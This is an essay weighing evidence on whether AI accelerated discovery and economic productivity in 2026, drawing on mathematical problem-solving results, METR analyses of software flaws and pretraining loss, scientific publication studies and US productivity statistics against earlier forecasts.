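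djbinder found no support for the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer can search for by trial and error. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given to one model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. They estimate very roughly that each result cost only $100 to $1,000 in computing.

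These counts cover answers to questions that mathematicians had already posed precisely, but they don't measure how useful the answers are. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he had no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them. Understanding 372 papers will take a long time unless people leave that to AI too.

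The counts also provide little evidence on whether ideas are getting harder to find, because nobody has compared them with the research effort behind them. The top 100 may provide a test fairly soon, since at the recent rate its remaining open problems would all be solved within about a year. If AI effort keeps rising but solutions become rare, that would be good evidence for Thorstad's view that machines also run out of easy discoveries.

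Medicine and materials science are unlikely to advance as quickly as mathematics. OpenAI's model produced nothing publishable on nine tenths of its problems, but this hardly mattered because a failed proof takes only a few hours of computing and a program can check many of the successful ones. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials also fail, but each failure takes years and costs millions of dollars.

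### Software flaws and algorithms

In its August 2026 note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, the AI evaluation group METR looked for faster discovery in every field where it could find a count of discoveries. The note came out before most of the mathematical results.

| Discovery | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a file-transfer program | 9 | 36 by late June |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by early August |
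| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 | 342 by early August |
| New papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics | 368 a month | 743 in July |

The growth in known flaws overstates the practical change. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws rose by 45% on the previous six months, while the number that attackers had exploited rose by 10%. Attackers may need time to exploit the newer flaws, but higher-severity flaws have also generally increased less than minor ones.

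Algorithms showed no clear acceleration in the seven long-running series that METR's note covers. These include the chess engine Stockfish, commercial optimisation software and a contest to train a small language model quickly. Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength since 2013. Only one of its updates credits a language model, and that update made the engine 0.6% faster.

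This is odd because a new chess engine is about as easy to test as a proof. So easy testing alone can't be enough to make AI discoveries come quickly. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on searching for software flaws. It also suggests that AI companies keep better algorithms secret, which could explain the lack of public progress in training methods but is unlikely to explain it in chess.

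### Progress in AI itself

AI research matters most for the idea of a software explosion. The most dramatic figure comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. A model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code.

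Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text typically rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. Given the usual relationship between loss and computing power, the fall in loss would be expected to slow.

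The simplest explanation may be that OpenAI fixed an old problem. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described the model it trained around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers produced most of the improvement, which looks sudden only because none of it reached a finished model earlier. Averaged over all four years, the loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, so the recent pace is about three times the average rather than seven.

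Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI made nearly all its progress in that period at later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Two broader indices of AI capability show no break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a later METR note. METR suggests that the gap between perplexity and capability measures may arise because models differ in how well they use longer answers, but calls this only a hypothesis.

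Even if a sevenfold acceleration were real, AI might not have caused it, since loss also falls when a company buys more computers. A more direct test would compare researchers' productivity with and without AI help, but this is very hard to do accurately. Benchmarks in which AI systems try to improve training algorithms are easier to run, but most have no human result for comparison, or only what people achieved in 8 or 40 hours. The benchmark tasks also often differ from frontier research, so a system might do well on them without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that AI companies use.

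METR compared AI models with human labour in a contest to speed up AI training. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of only about 1% and 1.5%. The apparent gains from two older models were random noise. The contest's organiser thought that about 70% of the ideas were usable in principle, but that most amounted to adjusting settings.

METR's experiment is probably a better guide to laboratory science than the mathematical results are. A training experiment costs money to repeat, and its results are noisy and may not hold at a larger scale, whereas a proof is either right or wrong. Chemists and biologists have all these problems too, and usually wait longer for results. However, the experiment covers a single task and didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

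The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is another reason for caution. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's task lengths with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasts imply that on 1 September the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. If Naam is right, calculations that start from METR's task lengths, such as Tadepalli's estimate of capability returns, may overstate how quickly AI is taking over research. But Naam also reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the most compelling evidence removed from the published version.

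### More papers on fewer topics

Outside mathematics and computing, most of the evidence concerns papers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Hao and co-authors examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received almost five times as many citations. But the range of topics shrank by 4.6%, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%, as AI-assisted work moved towards areas that already had plenty of data.

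Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so the threefold difference doesn't mean that AI triples a scientist's output. Another study that Castellacci and colleagues cite covers 2.1 million preprints and finds smaller increases, of 24% to 89% depending on the field and the author's background. The increases were largest among non-native English speakers, which suggests that much of the help is with writing. The study also finds an influx of papers with more complicated language and weaker content.

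The extra papers don't clearly contain more discoveries either. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined preprints up to June and found no increase in the number of theorems, figures or tables per paper. Output per author had risen since 2022, but mostly because papers had more authors, which raises each author's count even if the group writes no more papers.

A loss of 4.6% of topics is small beside these increases in output, but its direction is more worrying than its size. Researchers who crowd into the same topics duplicate more of each other's work, which lowers λ in the idea production function. And if AI draws scientists to questions they can answer with existing data, it does nothing to relieve the shortage of new experiments.

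### American productivity in 2026

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate. It was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The table compares the yearly figure with the Federal Reserve's and Li's figures for earlier periods, though those figures may cover slightly different parts of the economy.

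| Period | Growth of output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1974–95 | 1.5 |
| 1996–2003 | 3.3 |
| 2004–16 | 1.3 |
| Since 2023 | 2.5 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Productivity is growing faster than it did during the slowdown but much more slowly than it did during the computer boom. Its growth during AI's most remarkable year has been no faster than its average since 2023.

The 3.6% figure will probably be revised up. After its release, the government raised its estimate of GDP growth in the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). If the estimate of hours doesn't change, the revision should raise productivity growth in the quarter by about a percentage point, but growth over the year by only about a quarter of a point. Single quarters are a poor guide because growth varies so much between them. GDP grew at a rate of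 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

Several things besides the use of AI could have raised productivity. One is investment in AI, which adds to output while companies build data centres, even if the AI turns out not to be useful. Brown attributes part of the GDP revision to this investment, along with software investment and consumer spending. But most of the equipment is imported, and Furman estimates that the total effect on GDP is only 0.3%. Once the data centres are running, they raise output per hour by adding capital, so TFP is a better indicator of the effect of AI use. In Li's figures, output per hour has grown one percentage point faster since 2023 than before, but TFP has grown only 0.2 points faster.

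The business cycle also affects productivity. When customers spend more, firms can sell more without hiring by making fuller use of existing staff and machines. Private demand grew at a rate of 5.8% in the third quarter. Rising AI share prices contributed to this spending, so the AI boom may have raised productivity through the stock market as well as through AI tools.

Weak hiring could have pushed productivity in either direction. In Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics says that the labour force is growing slowly and total hours are growing more slowly than before, while output has kept rising. Firms that hire few beginners also have a more experienced workforce. But Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo thinks the frozen job market may be holding productivity back, because people change jobs partly to find work that suits their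 skills. Similarly, Decker and colleagues found that workers' moves between firms began to add less to productivity in the slowdown of the early 2000s.

The remainder that could come from AI use is small and hard to estimate, and even a fairly important effect would be hard to detect. Suppose productivity growth varies from its average by about 1.2 percentage points in a typical year for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI adds half a point a year, as Cowen expects, it would take more than 20 years of data to distinguish the effect from chance with reasonable confidence. If AI added three points a year, a year or two would be enough. The productivity figures are therefore fairly good evidence that AI hasn't brought explosive growth, but they can't show whether the economists who expect a modest effect or those who expect almost none are right.

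A revolution in mathematics is also compatible with ordinary GDP growth. The national accounts generally value a company's own research at cost. OpenAI's October release cost up to $1,000 for each of the 4,000 problems, so it would add at most about $4 million to an economy of more than $30 trillion. Any larger effect would come only when somebody uses the results to make something.

### The productivity J-curve

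In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that the gains from a technology like AI might appear late because firms must first invest in things that statisticians mostly don't count, such as new procedures, staff training and well-organised data.

Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit of output. Their firm takes five of them off production to reorganise the business around AI. Output falls to 95 while hours stay the same, so productivity appears to drop by 5%, although the five are building something valuable. When the five return to production, the 100 workers produce 110 units. Measured productivity then rises by 16%, although the true improvement is 10%. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like the letter J.

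Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% above its official level at the end of 2017, because official statistics missed some investment connected with computers and software.

The J-curve can fit almost any result. Low productivity growth can mean that firms are still investing, and a rise, like the one since 2023, can mean that they have started to benefit. To be a useful theory of AI, the J-curve has to predict how large the effects will be and when they will appear.

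The J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth, because unmeasured investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, it must rise by 1% of GDP every year. After five years, firms would be spending an extra 5% of GDP on it, twice what the country now spends on data centres and their equipment. An effort that large should show up in surveys of how employees spend their time, and if it didn't, the J-curve could not explain the absence of a boom from the figures.

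Individual firms provide another test of the theory. Those that reorganised around AI early should at first become less productive than similar firms, then overtake them. If they were still no more productive than those firms several years after they had finished reorganising, the theory would be wrong about AI, or at least about the AI they had bought.

### Brynjolfsson's wager with Gordon

Brynjolfsson has bet Robert Gordon that output per hour in American business outside farming will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the beginning of 2020 to the end of 2029. The stake is a few hundred dollars for charity.

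Brynjolfsson seems to be slightly ahead. Productivity has grown 2.5% a year since 2023, so average growth from 2020 to the third quarter of 2026 is above 1.8% if growth in 2020–22 averaged more than about 0.9%. It probably did, though the pandemic made those years erratic and official revisions could still change the result. If the average so far is 1.9%, Gordon needs growth to average less than about 1.6% over the remaining three and a quarter years, which would not be unusual by the standards of 2004–16.

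The bet is a better test of Gordon's general pessimism than of AI. Brynjolfsson could win because of investment, a strong business cycle or a lucky start to the decade. The threshold is also no higher than the median professional forecast in early 2026 for the following ten years. A win at 1.9% would therefore be very weak evidence about AI, while the 4–5% economic growth that Moll and Imas consider reasonable would be obvious without a bet.

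### Which forecasts have held up

The people who expected AI to do a lot of research were right about mathematics. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected mathematics and computer science to move ahead of fields that need experiments. Acemoglu was wrong to expect that AI trained on human work wouldn't outperform humans. Thorstad's argument is still unsettled, because it concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, and the amount of AI research has been growing fast.

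The productivity figures fit the forecasts of Jones and Cowen best. Both expected powerful AI to have a modest effect on GDP for years, Jones because of weak links and Cowen because so much of the economy resists change. Goldschlag and Ozimek's warning that more ideas might not bring a boom also fits, but the mathematical results are a poor test of it because few firms could have used them by now, even in a perfectly efficient market. Gordon was right that there would be no quick revolution in productivity, but his forecast of 1.3% growth has been too low since 2023.

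None of these views predicted that pickup in productivity, which began when AI tools were new and few firms had done much with them. In 2023, the median professional forecaster was as pessimistic about productivity growth as Gordon.

Writers on the software explosion expected AI companies to automate their own work first. Instead, AI systems have solved problems that defeated mathematicians for generations, while GPT-5.5 could speed up AI training by only about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. Standard growth models can't represent this difference because they add up all research effort as if a proof and a training experiment were the same kind of work.
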